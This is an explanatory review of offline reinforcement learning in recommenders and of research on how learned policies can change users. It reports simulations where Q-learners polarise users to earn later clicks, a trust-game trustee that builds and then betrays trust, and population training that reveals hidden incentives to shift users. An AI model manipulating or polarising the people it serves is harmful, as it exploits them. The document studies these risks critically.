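*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy for LinkedIn notifications that can wait, such as news of a colleague's work anniversary. Every few hours, the policy either sends the top message in a user's queue or holds it back. The state includes the number on the app's badge, the time of the user's last visit and the number of recent notifications. The reward is a visit to LinkedIn before the next decision. The team collected a week of logs from a small percentage of users, making some decisions at random so that the data covered both choices. They then trained a Q-learning network on these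 logs without further contact with users.

Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues (2022) extended the approach in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* to urgent notifications, which are dropped if held back. They also trained on a week of logs. Their reward adds visits and predicted clicks and subtracts a penalty for every notification sent. They tested one policy trained with plain Q-learning and another with conservative Q-learning, the pessimistic method of Kumar and colleagues.

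| Change from LinkedIn's previous system | Urgent notifications, plain Q-learning | Urgent notifications, conservative Q-learning | Messages that can wait, plain Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | no significant change | +0.24% | +0.30% |
| Weekly users | −0.69% | +0.18% | – |
| Notifications | +7.72% | −1.73% | −3.49% |
| Click rate | −7.79% | +2.26% | +4.53% |
| Users unfollowing notifications | – | – | −4.37% |

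When trained without pessimism, the policy for urgent notifications sent more of them and the number of weekly users fell, as expected if it had overestimated the value of sending. The policy for messages that can wait did well without pessimism, but the team had first screened its candidates offline. That screening matters because only 38 of 128 policies trained on the same data beat the logging policy in a simulation of the notification queue.

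LinkedIn deployed both systems fully. The reward for the policy that handles messages that can wait counted only visits, with no penalty for sending. The policy still learned to send fewer, better-timed messages, which brought people back more often. But when Prabhakar and colleagues raised the weight on visits in the reward for urgent notifications, the policies sent more of them in offline evaluation.

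### Pinterest and other work from 2026

Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, avoid reinforcement learning because it is hard to run across Pinterest's different pages. They first looked for early signs that an occasional user was about to become a regular one. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, about 4 per cent of whom went on to have two weeks with at least three active days each. Saving images and following long chains of related ones, which the team calls "rabbit holes", were among the best signs of this change, while skimming many images was often a bad sign.

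Pinterest's ranking models now predict some of these behaviours. One new target labels each image with the discounted sum of the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it in the session. The state is in effect the user's history, the action is the image's place in the ranking, and the sum has the same form as discounted reward in reinforcement learning. This is still supervised ranking with long-term labels, because the model learns to predict what followed each image in the log, not what could have followed if later choices had been better.

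In practice the difference may be small. YouTube's ranking system also learns to predict the total reward that followed a recommendation and then ranks by that prediction, and its engineers call this reinforcement learning. When Pinterest retrains on logs from a ranker that already favours long chains, the labels will also reflect that ranker's later choices.

In tests on the home feed, rewarding downloads and screenshots later in the session raised "successful sessions", meaning visits with at least one action such as a save or search, by 0.36 per cent. Total time in the app rose by 0.10 per cent. Rewarding saves later in the session raised the number of weekly users by 0.1 per cent. Similar rewards produced gains in search, related images and notifications.

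Another change lowered the ranking of images that people were likely to open and abandon almost at once. The first version counted any view under a second as abandonment for all users. It improved the overall figures for the home feed, but over a longer period engagement and retention fell among less regular users, who needed a shorter cutoff. With separate cutoffs for different groups of users, total time spent rose by 0.35 per cent, and users hid or reported fewer images.

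Researchers are also still developing strictly offline methods. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, from a team at AI VK in Moscow, uses a public log of five billion interactions with a music service. The state is the listener's history and the action is the next track. The reward is 1 for a like plus up to 0.1 for the share of the track played, with a discount factor of 0.9. YouTube's method applied the off-policy correction only to the current choice, while this one applies it to up to ten consecutive choices, so it can give a track more credit for what the new policy would do next.

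The team did not test the new policy live. Logged sessions had an average reward of 0.59. The estimate the team trusted most was 0.63 for the new policy, compared with 0.62 for the better of two supervised models. Plain importance weighting gave an estimate of 1.47 for the new policy. An operator who relied on that figure would have expected the policy to more than double the average reward of logged sessions.

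Newer generative recommenders write out their recommendations as a language model writes text, often using a short code for each item. Several of them use reinforcement learning, but not yet to maximise long-term use. The same VK paper argues that two deployed systems, OneRec and OxygenREC, learn to match an existing ranking model, and that a third, OneRec-Think, mostly learns to predict the user's next interaction through reasoning. Wang and colleagues also consider retention a difficult target for generative ranking. But if the ranking model that supplies the reward already favours engagement, a generator trained to match it will favour engagement too.

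### Why hundredths of a per cent matter

On a service with 300 million daily users, a rise of 0.2 per cent means 600,000 more people every day. Cai and colleagues say that on short-video platforms a change of 0.1 per cent in daily users, or 0.01 per cent in retention, is statistically significant. Ordinary week-to-week swings are much larger. In Xue and colleagues' data, a user's chance of returning the next day was about 70 per cent in one week and 81 per cent in another. A live test can detect such a small effect because it randomly splits millions of users into groups that go through the same good and bad weeks.

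The gains also build on each other. AURO improved on a system that already used reinforcement learning for retention. Faster development allows more attempts. Yuan and colleagues report that choosing policies offline saved one to three weeks of tuning on live users per round, and Pinterest cut the time needed to turn an idea for a new reward into an experiment from about three weeks to two days.

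Kuaishou's 0.45 per cent rise in app openings could mean that everyone opened the app slightly more often, or that one typical user in 220 doubled their openings and nobody else changed. The second would be far more worrying, and the published averages can't rule it out.

### What the papers measure about users' welfare

The published results from Kuaishou, LinkedIn and Pinterest include no measure of sleep, regret or problematic use. Cai and colleagues treat retention as a sign of satisfaction. The AURO paper's ethics statement covers only privacy. Liu and colleagues warn that a system optimised for clicks may keep recommending "addictive content", but they expect users to tire of it, which is part of their case for optimising retention instead. Their argument holds for content that people tire of, but content that people struggle to stay away from would raise retention, so their reward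 would favour it.

Several of the systems do improve the service by reducing things that users dislike. LinkedIn's policies sent fewer notifications, Pinterest users hid and reported fewer images, and AURO's users gave fewer "unlikes". Yuan and colleagues explain that intrusive notifications bring people back at first but may lead them to switch notifications off, which reduces later visits. An operator therefore has a commercial reason to remove annoyances that drive people away. It does not have that reason to help someone who enjoys every video but wishes they had stopped an hour ago, and that person has nothing to hide, report or unfollow.

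The tests are also short compared with the time that the feared harms may take to develop. LinkedIn trained and tested its policy for non-urgent messages within a single week, and Yuan and colleagues say that measuring engagement over about a year would cost too much. Kuaishou followed its users for more than 100 days but published only how often they came back. These results are good evidence that deployed policies can increase use, but they don't show whether the extra use harmed anyone.

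## How maximising engagement can work against the user

A policy can get people to use an app more by giving them a better service, which is no cause for complaint. Extra use can also work against the user in two ways. The reward may count time that people would rather have spent elsewhere, or the policy may change the user first to get more reward later, as when the teasers in the worked example made settled users restless. The first mechanism is more plausible because it requires no planning by the algorithm and no change in the user.

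### One user, two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare online content to a bowl of crisps at a party. A host who finds the bowl nearly empty may refill it, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Their model puts in the host's position a company that sincerely wants its users to be happy but can see only what they do.

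In the model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share one user, and the reflective self's preferences count as the user's own. Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, and the user then goes straight on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value v from each item while its interest lasts, and after each item there is a probability q that its interest lasts for another. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. This gives

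expected items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the reflective self wanted. The second covers the items the user watched after the reflective self wanted to stop. These bring no value, and each still reduces the benefit by W. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The reflective self can foresee how a visit will go, and it does not open the app if the expected benefit is negative.

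Set W at 1, v at 2 and q at 0.8, so that the reflective self wants five items on average.

| Feed | p | q | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Slightly moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as the user will bear | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

The last two feeds both double session length, but one eliminates the user's benefit and the other doubles it. A company that looks only at session length cannot tell them apart, and rewarding a policy for session length does not favour the better one.

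If the company makes the moreish feed any more moreish, the user stops coming, and the average session drops from ten items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no benefit. They connect this result to heavy users who one day announce they are deleting their accounts.

Moreish content is not always bad for people, since content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that v = 2 + p. As p rises from 0 to 0.55, the benefit grows from 5 to about 6.5 and the session lengthens from five items to just over six. After that the benefit falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9 and the session is 14.5 items long. An operator who surveyed users while p was still below 0.55 would find engagement and satisfaction rising together, and could easily conclude that more engagement always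 brings more satisfaction.

Engagement can also be a misleading measure when the user has no impulsive self. A long series of instructional videos may keep people watching for longer than one short video that answers their question. With p at 0, a feed with q at 0.9 and v at 1.3 keeps the user for ten items and gives a benefit of 3, compared with five items and a benefit of 5 at the starting point. Kleinberg and colleagues show that whenever maximising engagement fails the user, it has picked content that is either more moreish, or both more drawn out and less valuable. Maximising engagement comes close to maximising the user's benefit if nothing in the catalogue is very moreish and everything has roughly the same value.

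The model gives some support to companies that reward retention instead of watch time, because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. With v at 2 and q at 0.8, a user visits only if their time is worth less than 10 divided by the number of items in a session. When sessions grow from five items to eight, this limit falls from 2 to 1.25, and users whose time is worth between those two amounts stop visiting. Longer sessions among fewer visitors are therefore a warning sign, and a reward that counts returning users would reflect the loss. But this works only if people open the app deliberately. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a video embedded elsewhere can draw people in without a deliberate decision, and so can a notification or a habit.

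There is evidence that people are divided in this way. *Digital addiction* (2026) estimates that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for about a third of social media use on average. In the example, if a third of the items were unwanted, a session would have 7.5 items and the benefit would be 2.5, half of what it could be. The estimate suggests that the second term in the equations is too large to ignore, although it does not measure quite the same thing as the model and does not show how much of the problem comes from recommenders.

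Some problems would remain even if systems maximised a perfect measure of benefit instead of engagement. *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?* (Dai, Flanigan and colleagues, 2024) studies systems whose goal matches users' welfare exactly but which learn only when a user visibly reacts. People may reply to a provocative post and say nothing about an educational one. When a type of content draws more reactions, some learning algorithms show it more often as a result, others show it less often, and others are almost unaffected, though all of them perform well by the usual measure.

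### When an algorithm changes its own inputs

The users in the two-selves model never change. The second mechanism depends on their changing in response to what they see.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for this kind of feedback, meaning a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. A news recommender can cause it by changing who its users are, for example when inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. It can also change what existing users want. Such changes are not necessarily harmful. A system that warns drivers of collisions, for example, is supposed to change what happens next. The worry is that a recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making its users easier to predict.

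Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive *present* if causing the shift would raise performance. It is *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn to cause the shift, and *hidden* if not. It is *pursued* if the learner actually does so. An engineer may wrongly judge a system safe because it has never pursued the incentive, if some detail of the training is hiding the incentive and the next upgrade will reveal it.

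One test of this used a very small game. At each step, the learner can take half a point now and lose a full point at the next step, or it can hold back. With a discount factor of 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the learner should always take the half point. A learner that holds back is acting to increase its future reward, which a short-sighted system is not supposed to do.

Simple learners almost always behaved as intended. But when Krueger and colleagues trained many of them side by side, repeatedly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best, the population often learned to give up immediate reward for more reward later. Each learner was still trained only on immediate reward, but those that had given some up earlier had higher scores by the time the worst were replaced, so they were more likely to be kept and copied. A company that runs several versions of a recommender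 and keeps the one with the best long-term results is selecting in the same way, though more slowly.

Q-learning failed the test even without selection. In three of five runs with the discount factor at 0, it held back 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The learner could not observe its previous action and tended to repeat it. When it held back, it had usually held back the step before too, so the rewards it received for holding back were relatively high.

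A fixed log can contain the same problem. If the old system repeated its previous choice 90 per cent of the time, and the logged state omits that choice, the average logged reward in this game would be −0.1 for holding back and −0.4 for taking the half point. A policy based only on predicted immediate reward would then hold back, although taking the half point always gives more reward at the moment of choice. A policy trained with a discount factor of 0 can therefore still favour actions that increase later reward through their effect on the user.

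Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something. Showing a type of article always increases that kind of user's interest in it, and users become more or less loyal to the service depending on how much the top article interests them. Over 20 trials, recommenders trained with selection were quicker to learn to predict clicks than those trained without it. Their users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users shifted sooner. The difference appeared only among recommenders that predicted more than 60 per cent of clicks correctly. A remedy that kept moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had made earlier, worked in the small tests but not in this one.

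Krueger and colleagues describe offline training as a common but "potentially brittle" way of hiding the incentive. It works when a model learns to predict a user's next click from separate rows of data, because nothing in its training connects a recommendation with what the user wants a week later. Offline *reinforcement* learning restores that connection by taking into account the state that follows each action.

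### Polarising users to earn more later

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans, examines reinforcement learning directly. Kasirzadeh and Evans draw a *causal influence diagram*, which uses arrows to show how a system's decisions, the world and the rewards affect each other. A system has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Their diagram of a recommender contains two kinds of path:

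recommendation → recorded behaviour → reward

recommendation → user's interests → later recorded behaviour → reward

The designer wants the system to use the first path, by finding articles the user will like. The second path runs through the user, whose interests affect everything in the log but are not recorded in it. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe two students who click on the same three articles about university politics, one because she cares about politics and the other because his friends are in the photographs. Their logs are identical, but they will probably respond differently to an article about national politics.

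Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering in two stages. It is *learnable* if the system can affect the user's interests and would get more reward by doing so. A policy *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on interests. Researchers can't run this comparison on real people, but they can run it in a simulation by changing one line of code. Under this definition, the clicks that the system is rewarded for are genuine, but they come from a person whom the system has changed.

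In their small simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 for every click. A "strong left" user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance for each of the others. A "moderate left" user starts at 30 per cent for left-wing posts, 25 per cent for centrist posts and 10 per cent for right-wing posts. Two users on the right mirror these, and a centrist starts at 40 per cent for centrist posts and 20 per cent for each of the others. The recommender's only inputs are how many posts it has shown from each source and how many the user clicked on.

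Tampering is possible because of one rule, which is that each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on left-wing posts goes up by some factor, to a limit of 75 per cent. Right-wing users who see left-wing posts likewise become more likely to click on right-wing ones. The rule simplifies research findings that seeing opposing views made some people more partisan.

A planner could get more clicks by using this effect. If each right-wing post raised a strong-left user's chance of clicking a left-wing post by a tenth, seven of them would raise it from 40 per cent to the limit. Showing 30 left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average, while showing seven right-wing posts and then 23 left-wing ones would get about 18.

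Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999, then ran it 10,000 times on each user. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed who the user was. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, although the user was unlikely to click on them. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing posts to a user who was now more left-wing. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user could not be polarised and got centrist posts. The same three phases appeared with partisan users who were not included in training, and retraining the recommender produced much the same policy.

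A crude comparison policy showed random posts for the first ten recommendations and then stuck to whichever source had done best. It got a similar number of clicks, though its random posts also polarised some users by accident. Kasirzadeh and Evans regard this as a further reason for concern, because training produced a policy that tampered with users even though one that did not rely on polarising them could do about as well. The result is also mildly encouraging, since an operator might lose little by choosing the other policy.

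### Are predictable users worth more?

Stuart Russell argues more broadly in *Human Compatible* that the way to maximise clicks is to change users' preferences so that they become more predictable. A system that can predict what someone will click on can supply it. Freitas-Groff (2021) quotes Russell's passage in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* and calls it bold and surprising.

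Making users more predictable sometimes increases engagement. If a user wants football on half of all days and cooking on the other half, and the recommender cannot distinguish the two kinds of day, half of its recommendations fail. Persuading the user to want football every day would prevent those failures. But greater predictability can also mean less engagement. A person who never clicks is perfectly predictable but generates no reward. Someone whose chance of clicking rises from 10 to 40 per cent becomes harder to predict but clicks four times as often. Maximising clicks or minutes therefore rewards a policy for making people more responsive, and for making them more predictable only where that increases engagement. In Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, the system was scored on the accuracy of its predictions, so making users more predictable raised its score directly.

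A platform that sells predictions can also earn money directly by changing users' behaviour to match them. In *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, Shmueli and Tafti (2020) analyse a hypothetical platform that wants to sell an insurer predictions of how much drivers will use an app at the wheel. The platform predicts each driver's use for the following week, then adjusts its notifications to push drivers towards the predicted figures. This makes the predictions look good to the insurer, but it also makes the drivers who looked dangerous become dangerous. Shmueli and Tafti doubt that old logs would be enough to do this. Logs could show how users respond in general, but steering a particular driver towards a predicted figure requires feedback from that driver along the way.

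### Simulated users who overuse an app

*Balancing Benefits and Risks* examines when people lose control of how much they use an app, whereas the simulations so far concern what people want. Its simulated user is also a reinforcement learning program, and it chooses in two ways. The habitual part repeats actions that were rewarded before, while the goal-directed part learns how one state leads to another and plans ahead. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much weight planning gets. The user moves between being healthy, being neutral, using the app, and suffering the after-effects of overuse. The recommender can offer four kinds of content and learns which the user accepts.

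The team ran each setting 900 times and counted a user as addicted if it had not found the best long-term strategy. Users that gave more weight to planning became addicted less often. The recommender reliably found the content that the user liked best, and the team concludes that it could exploit those preferences and foster dependence. In another version, the team set the user's chance of reaching the healthy state to zero, to represent people who cannot see what they are missing. The number of addicted users rose sharply. This is not very surprising, because a user that never experiences the better life cannot learn that it is better. The definition of addiction is also much looser than a clinical one, since a user that is merely slow to learn would meet it.

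*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) reports 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. When most content was highly addictive for a user, a recommender that maximised engagement usually produced addictive behaviour. When most content was not highly addictive, the same recommender gradually lost the user to healthier alternatives. Moderate use was rare in either case, and the result depended heavily on the type of user assumed. The team then added a second module that was rewarded when users turned content down and penalised when they stayed too long. At first many users left the app entirely, but letting both modules learn from every interaction produced more moderate use.

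These recommenders were all *bandits*, which learn how much reward each option gives and favour the best one, without planning ahead. The simulated users ended up worse off because the recommender kept offering what they accepted, which an ordinary recommender also does.

### Where the simulations are weak

The simulations show that an algorithm will exploit a way of influencing users if someone has built one into the simulation. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule that opposing posts polarise people, and Krueger and colleagues stress that users in their news service change "by construction". If opposing posts made people slightly more moderate, the same Q-learner would gain nothing by showing them. The simulated partisans also have no friends or other sources of news, and they do not calm down with time. Real changes of opinion may fade before the policy can benefit from them.

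A policy can also change people without planning ahead. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) represents a user's tastes and each item's qualities as directions in space. The user's liking for an item is 1 if the two directions match and 0 if they are at right angles. Each time a user sees something they like, their tastes turn slightly towards it. Suppose the liking starts at 0.2 and the step size, which sets how strongly each viewing affects the user, is 0.1. The liking is about 0.8 after the user has seen the item 20 times, and 0.96 after 30 times. A recommender that keeps showing the same mildly liked item will therefore eventually score very well, even though it didn't choose the item for its effect on anyone and the item is still worth only 0.2 by the user's original tastes.

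This weakens the case for singling out reinforcement learning but doesn't eliminate it. A short-sighted recommender would not normally show a strong-left user seven right-wing posts that they dislike, because it would lose clicks on each one. A recommender that plans ahead can accept fewer clicks now in order to change the user. Short-sighted learners sometimes arrive at the same behaviour by accident, as the trap in Krueger and colleagues' game shows, but a planner searches for it.

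Changes in behaviour can also have a more innocent explanation. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* attributes the lasting effect on users' feeds in the field experiment with late-night reminder videos to the system discovering interests it had underrated. A user who watches far more cooking videos in June than in January may have acquired a taste for cooking, or may always have liked it but only recently been offered cooking videos. Both cases can produce the same log, although only the first is a preference shift.

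Noise in the data can also hide an effect. Suppose that one opposing post raises a strong-left user's chance of clicking on the next left-wing post from 40 to 40.8 per cent. A standard statistical test would need about 59,000 observations with the opposing post and as many without it to detect the difference reliably. No individual produces that much data, so a policy could not learn the effect for one person alone. A large service gathers far more than that from all its users, so noise would do little to stop a policy from learning effects that many people share. A more serious obstacle is that the old system did not show opposing posts at random. If it showed them mostly to people who were already becoming more partisan, the posts would appear in the log to have a strong effect even if they had none. The policy might then show people many posts they dislike without polarising anyone.

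### What it would take on a real service

For user tampering to work at scale, what people see has to change what they do later, and the change has to last long enough to make up for the clicks lost in causing it. If opposing posts raised the chance of a click by only a fiftieth each time, the tactic would lose clicks overall in a session of 30 posts. It would gain clicks only with 39 or more posts ahead. A policy can therefore benefit from exploiting small effects, but only if it optimises far enough into the future.

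Deployed systems optimise over different lengths of time. YouTube's 2019 recommender had a horizon of 4 to 10 hours, too short for it to be rewarded for a slow change of opinion. At Kuaishou's discount factor of 0.95 per session, if someone opens the app five times a day, a session four days away counts for 36 per cent as much as the current one, and a session a month away counts for less than a thousandth as much. That is long enough to exploit a mood or a half-finished series, but not a gradual political conversion. The company can select for slower effects when it chooses between versions of a policy. If it keeps whichever version has the most users after 100 days, roughly the length of Kuaishou's test, it will favour any slow effect that contributed to the result, even one beyond the algorithm's own horizon.

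To change what people believe, the policy also needs enough control over what they see. The simulated recommender chose every post. Kuaishou's policy, however, cannot pick out a right-wing video with its eight weights, and LinkedIn's policies control only the sending of notifications. These controls are better suited to changing when and how long people use an app than what they believe.

Finally, the log has to contain evidence that the tactic works. The state must include some trace of the change in the user, or the policy can't detect when the tactic has worked. The old system must also have tried each step often enough that pessimism doesn't rule it out, though not necessarily in order, because stitching can combine steps from different parts of the log. The tactic must also bring in more reward than giving people what they already like, and in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation it barely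 did.

The two-selves mechanism requires much less. Some of the content has to be moreish, and the reward has to count the minutes people spend on it after they have had enough. A short-video feed that includes watch time in its reward probably meets both conditions already, whatever algorithm trains it. Offline reinforcement learning would make matters worse mainly by being better at finding the sequence of videos that is hardest for each user to stop watching.

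## Experiments in which learned policies steered people

Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated users became more partisan because the researchers wrote a rule that made them do so. A policy can exploit a weakness in real people only if the weakness exists and can be learned from the data. Researchers have tested whether policies can do this in a few small games, by training them on records of earlier players and then trying them on new players.

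### Two squares with equal rewards

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (PNAS, 2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan used a game of 100 choices between two squares. After each choice, a smiley face shows that the player has won a cent, and a sad face shows that they have won nothing. Before each choice, a program decides whether each square carries a reward. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, and its objective is to make the player choose one square, the target, as often as possible. Players never see whether the square they didn't choose carried a reward.

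Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a small neural network on the recorded choices of 484 people who had played without such an opponent. The network learned to predict each player's next choice from the choices and rewards so far. The team then froze the network and used it as a simulated player to train a second program by Q-learning. The second program received a point each time the simulated player chose the target. It did not interact with real people until its training was over, so this was offline reinforcement learning with a model of the user. The team mentions learning directly from the log as an alternative, but preferred a simulated player because it makes the finished policy easier to interpret.

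When 157 new people played against the finished program, they chose the target 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 76.4 per cent for the simulated player. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the gap may exist because the people who supplied the training data differed from those in the test. Some people were also easier to steer than others. *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 reanalysis by George, Iyer and colleagues, classes 36 per cent of subjects as resistant.

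The program succeeded by controlling what players found out. It tended to reward the target when the player was likely to choose it, and to put rewards on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose that one. In one simulated game, it opened with a run of rewards on the target. Once the player had settled on that square, the program rewarded it less often, which saved rewards for later and hardly affected the player's choices. When the player strayed, the program rewarded the target more often for a while. A player who finished such a game believing that the target was the better square would have been mistaken, because the rewards they had seen favoured it but the full set of rewards on offer did not.

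These tactics worked well only on the kind of player the program had practised against. The program trained on human data got a simulated Q-learner to choose the target only 55.2 per cent of the time. A program trained against Q-learners got them to choose it 73.4 per cent of the time, but got the network that imitated people to do so only 58.1 per cent of the time. Dan and Loewenstein, who devised the game, had found the same pattern in simulations in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). A fixed reward schedule optimised for the right model of the player produced 64 per cent target choices. One optimised for the wrong model produced 53 per cent, less than the 55 per cent produced by simply putting the target's rewards first and the other square's rewards last. An operator with a poor model of its users would gain little from this kind of steering.

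### Mistakes and trust

Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method in two other games. One was a test of self-control with 350 trials. Players press a key when they see a "go" signal and hold back when they see a "no-go" signal, which appears in a tenth of the trials. The program could change only the order of the signals, and it received no information about how the player was doing. It had been trained on a network that imitated 770 earlier players.

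The 139 people who faced the program's ordering made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. That is about 23 per cent more, but only about two extra errors per person. The program spread the no-go signals over the whole game but put more of them near the end, when people slip more often. Putting them all at the end would probably have backfired, because players would have needed to stay alert only briefly. The analysis excluded people with 32 or more errors, so it does not show how the least attentive players would have responded.

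In the other game, which was about trust, an investor receives 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and can send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to pay back. People played the investor and the program played the trustee. Dezfouli and colleagues first recorded 232 people playing against random repayments and trained a network to imitate them. They then used this network to train two trustees that differed only in their reward. The first was rewarded with the money it kept. The second received only a penalty in the last round, equal to the gap between the two players' total earnings.

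The selfish trustee, which played 209 people, earned significantly more than a trustee that made random repayments. It began with high repayments, cut them sharply once people were investing, and paid back nothing in the last round. The fair trustee played 155 people, and the gap between its earnings and the investors' was smaller than with the selfish or random trustee. It also had to win trust first, because it can't equalise earnings when investments are too small. An investor who sends x units keeps 20 − x and the trustee gets at most 3x, so the investor always ends the round ahead if x is below 5. If the investor sends 10 units, the trustee can pay back 10 of the 30 it receives, which leaves both players with 20.

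Someone who invested little would therefore have seen generous early repayments from both trustees. The method worked equally well for exploiting people and for treating them fairly, and the researchers chose between the two by changing the reward.

### What learning added

The learned policy in the two-square game was less impressive than a comparison with 50 per cent suggests. Dan and Loewenstein had devised the game for a competition to find the best way of biasing players. The competition's results, published in 2025, are the closest thing to a replication, because new people played the same game under the same limit of 25 rewards per square.

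*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the entry with the strongest effect among 3,521 players. The entry was a rule the team wrote by hand, on the theory that people like regular patterns. It rewarded the target in a regular, slowly changing rhythm while the player kept choosing it, and broke the rhythm when the player strayed. Its 262 players chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time, practically the same as with the trained program. The team's best fixed schedule, which ignored the player's choices, reached about 64 per cent, according to *Behind RaCaS*, the team's own account of the competition.

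Anyone with some insight into how people choose can therefore achieve most of the effect in this game. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, nevertheless conclude that mathematical models of choice were the most successful way to shape behaviour. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the most successful schedule was based on CATIE, a model that combines several habits of choice, and that it beat schedules based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. This finding probably concerns only schedules fixed in advance; otherwise it would contradict the result of Shani-Narkiss and colleagues.

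Dezfouli and colleagues applied one method to three quite different games, and in each it found tactics suited to that game, so nobody had to work out how to fool people. For a service with hundreds of features and many kinds of user, avoiding that work may matter more than a few extra percentage points of effectiveness in any one feature.

The players whom the hand-written rule manipulated in the competition had very little to lose. Under that rule, people who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, while the rest found 24.6. The difference, worth 3.4 cents, gives an idea of what steering cost the players.

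Other researchers have since used the two-stage design to help people. *Cognitive Exoskeleton* (2025), a project on visual feedback, trains a simulated user to generate unlimited data, then trains a second program on those data to regulate real users' behaviour. It uses a simulated user because tuning the second program directly on people would require repeated user studies.

### A cooking partner trained on other people's games

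In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained policies directly on logs, without a simulated player. They used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and make, plate and deliver soup. The logs came from pairs of people and contained 20 games of 1,200 steps under the ordinary rules, plus five in which one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients to the counters, without the other player knowing.

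The researchers then changed the goal. In one kitchen, soups delivered by the policy's human partner earned double, and in another, soups containing only tomatoes did. The players in the logs had been pursuing other goals, so the team recalculated the logged rewards under the new rules and trained a policy with conservative Q-learning.

Ten people played with the finished policies, for a total of 30 games of 400 steps with each method in each kitchen. The offline policy earned more than policies that imitated all the logged games or only the ten best, and more than a policy trained against copies of itself in a simulator. In one game in the first kitchen, it put a plate on the counter near its partner and went to fetch ingredients. The partner dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. Hong and colleagues found no example of this full tactic in the logs. The policy had combined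 parts of it that did appear there, such as a player picking up a plate by mistake and leaving it on a counter.

The team also notes that scores were much higher in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. This is weaker evidence of influence, because no one can deliver soup until the first pot has cooked, and people may improve with practice.

In a second experiment, the policy also estimated its partner's current plan from recent moves. Tomato soup again earned double, and players could block each other's way in the kitchens. The policy learned to block its partner's path to the onions until the partner seemed to be heading elsewhere, and then returned to its own work. With people, it scored higher than four other methods, including ordinary offline reinforcement learning. As a stronger control, the researchers then replaced the human partner with a script that always went for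 the onions, whatever the policy did. All the methods scored about the same with this partner, so the policy's advantage with people came from changing what they did rather than from cooking better.

The two experiments support different claims. The first shows a tactic that was absent from the logs, but it did not use the scripted partner. The second used the scripted partner, but its logs came from games in which one player knew about the tomato bonus and had reason to try to influence the other. Hong and colleagues leave open whether one system could both invent new tactics and adapt them as the partner's plans change. The sample of ten people is also very small, however many games each person played.

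This influence did not harm the partners, because the policy was trying to raise a shared score. Some of it was also visible, since a player can see another cook standing in the way. Hong and colleagues still call influence a double-edged sword. They give recommender systems as the obvious example of the danger, because influence towards the wrong objective there wastes people's time and polarises them.

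### A recommender built to polarise

The designers of all these policies chose their goals openly, but none of the policies was meant to change what people believe. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis (Sparr, 2022), simulates an operator who wants to change people's beliefs. The designer chose a reward that would encourage polarisation, which in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation was a side effect of maximising clicks.

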